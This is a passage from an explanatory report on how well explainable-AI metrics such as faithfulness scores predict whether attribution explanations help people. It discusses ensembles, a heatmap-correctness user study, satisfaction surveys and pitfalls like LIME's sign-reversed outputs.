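The simple-average ensemble had less than half the average faithfulness error of the 12 methods and was also more stable than they were on average, so using it is better than picking one of them at random. But the best of the 12 might have done as well as the ensemble.

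The ensemble in the bottom row shows how a higher score can mislead. It learned from outlines people had drawn around the objects, and it was the best at highlighting those objects but the worst at reflecting what the model used.

The quality weights in the third row reward stability and "consistency", which measures how much an explanation changes when someone swaps in a different model. If less change counts as better, the constant attribution would get the highest score on both. Rescaling can also mislead, because subtracting the average from each explanation can turn a positive attribution negative. Bob could then read evidence for a prediction as evidence against it.

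### Whether people do better with higher-scoring explanations

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best experiment on this question. Its 200 participants saw graphs of a value changing over time, which a simulated AI sorted by whether one short section had a peak or a valley. A heatmap marked the section the AI had used, but for some participants it was partly in the wrong place. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, everyone predicted the AI's answers for 20 new graphs, where guessing would get 50% right.

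| Overlap between the heatmap and the true section | Average accuracy | People who could describe the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large differences in correctness clearly mattered. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when overlap dropped from 100% to 70%, and below 70% it had little room to fall further. The effect of dropping from 100% to 85% could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2, so the study doesn't show whether small improvements help. Even with perfect heatmaps, only 23 of 51 people got at least 80% of the answers right.

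The conditions of this study favored the idea that better scores help people. Baer and colleagues knew the right answer and set the overlap exactly, whereas Alice has only an estimate from an imperfect metric. The heatmap was also the only information people had for the task.

Studies with real metrics have found weaker links. Baer and colleagues review three older image studies. Two found no clear relationship between metric scores and human performance. In the third, which of three methods came out best depended on whether they were judged by metrics, task performance or people's own ratings. These results are hard to interpret because the explanations also differed in appearance and people could often solve the task from the picture alone. For counterfactual explanations, *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that automated metrics matched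 human ratings only weakly, and that combining several metrics didn't reliably help.

Baer and colleagues' experiment also shows why satisfaction surveys like PnPXAI's are weak evidence. Of the people shown the worst heatmaps, 37% agreed that they understood the AI, although as a group they did only slightly better than guessing. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation, whatever its quality, raises satisfaction compared with none.

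### What Alice can use a score for

The evidence is strongest for using scores to rule out bad settings. A metric like faithfulness correlation reliably detects heavy damage to an explanation, so Alice could add a constant attribution as a third control, alongside the random and all-zero ones, and discard any settings that don't clearly beat all three.

Scores can also reveal bugs. For regression models, the standard LIME software stores its results under two labels, one with the signs reversed. Selbæk and Hammer picked the wrong one during development, which reversed the sign of every effect and made the rebuilt predictions worse than guessing the average. Alice's diabetes model is a regression, so she could make the same mistake, and the attributions would look normal.

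It's also reasonable to compare settings that affect how accurately a method computes its answer, such as the number of samples, as long as the baseline stays fixed. Small differences in score are weak evidence, because a search favors settings that scored well by chance. With early stopping, AutoXAI's infidelity score for one group of settings had a standard deviation of 0.78 around an average of −5.00. If 25 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still score about 1.5 points better than average. Rescoring the top setting on new patients, preferably with a second metric, would remove most of this apparent advantage.

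Broader evidence now also indicates that scores aren't comparable between datasets. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) scored LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 datasets and concluded that the scores depended mainly on the data. *Unifying VXAI* notes that few metrics have a threshold for a good explanation, so Alice can't look up the score she needs.

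None of these scores can prove that an explanation is true. A faithfulness score covers only the changes the test made to the input, and a medically plausible heatmap, like PnPXAI's for liver tumours, doesn't prove this either. To find out whether her explanations help Bob, Alice could hide the model's predictions for some new patients and see whether he guesses those predictions more accurately with the explanations than without.
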